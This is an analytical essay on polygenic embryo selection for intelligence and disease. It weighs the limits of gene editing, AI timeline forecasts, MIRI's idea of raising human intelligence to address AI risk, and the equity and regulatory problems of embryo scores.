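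*人类胚胎首次实现精准基因编辑* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes divided reactions to precise gene editing in human embryos. Greg Neely of the University of Sydney praised the work as more careful and more ethical than earlier attempts. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, worries that it will inspire wealthy people to try editing embryos themselves.

They would gain very little by editing for intelligence. Gwern's reasoning amounts to

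expected gain = number of edits × effect of each × chance that the variant is the causal one

If five edits can be made safely, each worth 0.2 IQ points and each with a 10% chance of targeting the causal variant, the expected gain is 0.1 points. A polygenic score works just as well with a variant that lies near the causal one, but editing that nearby variant does nothing. Models such as AlphaGenome could contribute most by identifying the causal variants. If AI identified all of them with certainty, the expected gain would rise tenfold, to one point.

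Gene editing would require 27 edits to match what selection among five embryos already offers. If each edit had a 95% chance of succeeding in each cell of a two-cell embryo, all 27 would succeed in both cells only 6% of the time. The number of edits that can be made safely may rise, since by 2019 researchers had made about 2,600 edits of repeated sequences in a single cell. For now, editing is a possible treatment for serious single-gene diseases but adds almost nothing to selection for complex traits.

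### A child selected in 2026 and the forecasts for AI

A child whose parents select an embryo at the end of 2026 will be born in 2027 and turn 18 in 2045. A career in research would begin in the early or mid-2050s. Several forecasters expect AI to outperform human experts long before then.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that 2027 will probably bring AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human AI researchers. Their estimates for this milestone range from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because AI now helps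 with the research.

These forecasts can change quickly. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of such an acceleration by November at under 4%. All the dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, although Lifland and colleagues strongly recommend slowing it.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence somewhat later, by 2030, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The child would then be three. Mowshowitz also reports that there are many sceptics. *SRG 4*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reported that experts in 2014 tended to expect human-level AI around the middle of the century. If that estimate proves right, the child would be in their early twenties when it arrives. The early forecasts all have the same implication for embryo selection, so the argument does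 not depend on whether the date is 2027 or 2035.

### If AI does the thinking, what is a higher IQ worth?

One view is that selecting embryos for intelligence will matter little, because the financial case for it relies on past labour markets. Shulman and Bostrom cite studies in which an extra IQ point raises wages by about 1%. Gwern values a point at between $3,270 and $16,151 over a lifetime, in 2016 dollars. Choosing among five embryos would realistically gain three points, worth roughly $10,000 to $48,000. If AI can do all white-collar work by the time the child looks for a job, nobody knows whether employers will still pay more for a higher IQ.

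The effect on inequality could shrink for the same reason. A gap of a few IQ points between rich and poor families would matter less if income came mainly from owning companies, land or computers, although economic inequality might then be worse. Intelligence would still help people understand the world and make decisions, and some parents would want it for their children even if it didn't raise their pay.

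This argument applies less to selection against disease, because health is valuable with or without a job. But AI might also speed up medicine, perhaps enough to cure type 2 diabetes before a child born in 2027 reaches the usual age of onset.

### Smarter people as a response to AI risk

Others draw the opposite conclusion. If the main danger is that people build AI they cannot control, more capable people might be better at preventing it. MIRI considered this in 2013 and thought that iterated selection might be one of only two ways of raising human intelligence powerful enough to matter, along with whole brain emulation (running a simulated brain on a computer). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and have suggested using the time to make humans smarter. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen worked on AI safety at MIRI before founding the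 Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes reproductive technologies of this kind.

MIRI also gave the main argument against its own idea, which is that a smarter humanity might be wiser but might also build dangerous AI sooner. Work on making AI more capable is easier to divide among many people than work on making it safe, so a larger supply of talent could speed up capabilities more than safety. A participant in the 2014 discussion objected that smarter people can come up with more dangerous ideas. Another favoured studying the proposal but thought AI safety had too little funding to divert any of it to biology.

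Present-day embryo selection could not increase the supply of exceptional researchers much. In the earlier example, with 7,200 selected American children a year and a gain of seven IQ points, about 30 more children a year would have an IQ above 145. Nearly 5,000 American children born each year will score that high without selection. A large increase would require large batches of lab-made eggs or iterated selection, and neither exists.

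The timing argument is even harder to answer. AI that surpassed human experts might solve the remaining problems with lab-made eggs within a few years, but the children would still take about two decades to grow up, and the AI would already exist. Selection could help with AI safety only if something delayed advanced AI for 25 years or more. An international halt might do that, so Yudkowsky and Soares's position is at least consistent. Raising children to solve the problem is not a realistic plan for anyone who expects neither a long halt nor slow progress.

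### What embryo scores suggest about AI and human populations

Embryo scores are an early example of machine predictions influencing which people are born. Most are weighted sums, and large biobanks have improved them more than recent AI has, so they are better evidence about prediction from big datasets in general than about neural networks.

Companies began openly selling intelligence scores in 2025, and no child selected with one will be an adult before the 2040s. A trial of embryo screening for diabetes would produce results around 2090. Herasight and Nucleus have both tested their scores on adult siblings, but nobody yet knows how selected children will turn out. Faster progress makes this harder to learn, because a company may replace a score several times before the first children selected with it reach secondary school.

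Private decisions can also add up to a change that no one chose. So far the total is tiny, about 0.014 IQ points across the population even under fairly generous assumptions. But unlike with most parental choices, thousands of couples may rely on the same few polygenic scores, and an error or side effect in a shared score would not average out across families the way luck does. In a simulation in Gusev's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, choosing the best of ten embryos for education raised the risk of bipolar disorder by about 0.4 percentage points. If 1,000 couples did this, about four more of their children would have the disorder, and no single family could tell that the score was responsible.

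The influence of training data is the best supported of these points. Averaged over many traits, scores trained mostly on Europeans give Caribbean couples in Britain about half the gain they give Europeans, and new algorithms have closed only part of the gap. Still, money currently excludes far more people than ancestry does. Couples who cannot pay for IVF would not benefit even from a score that worked equally well for everyone.

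American device law has largely failed to cover these products, because a company can analyse a data file without touching an embryo or recommending one. British couples were able to send files to Herasight for the same reason. A company can move its software to another country, but the biopsy and the transfer have to happen in a clinic, where a regulator can inspect them. France and Germany restrict the embryo testing that would produce the data, and Britain regulates the clinic that carries out the transfer.
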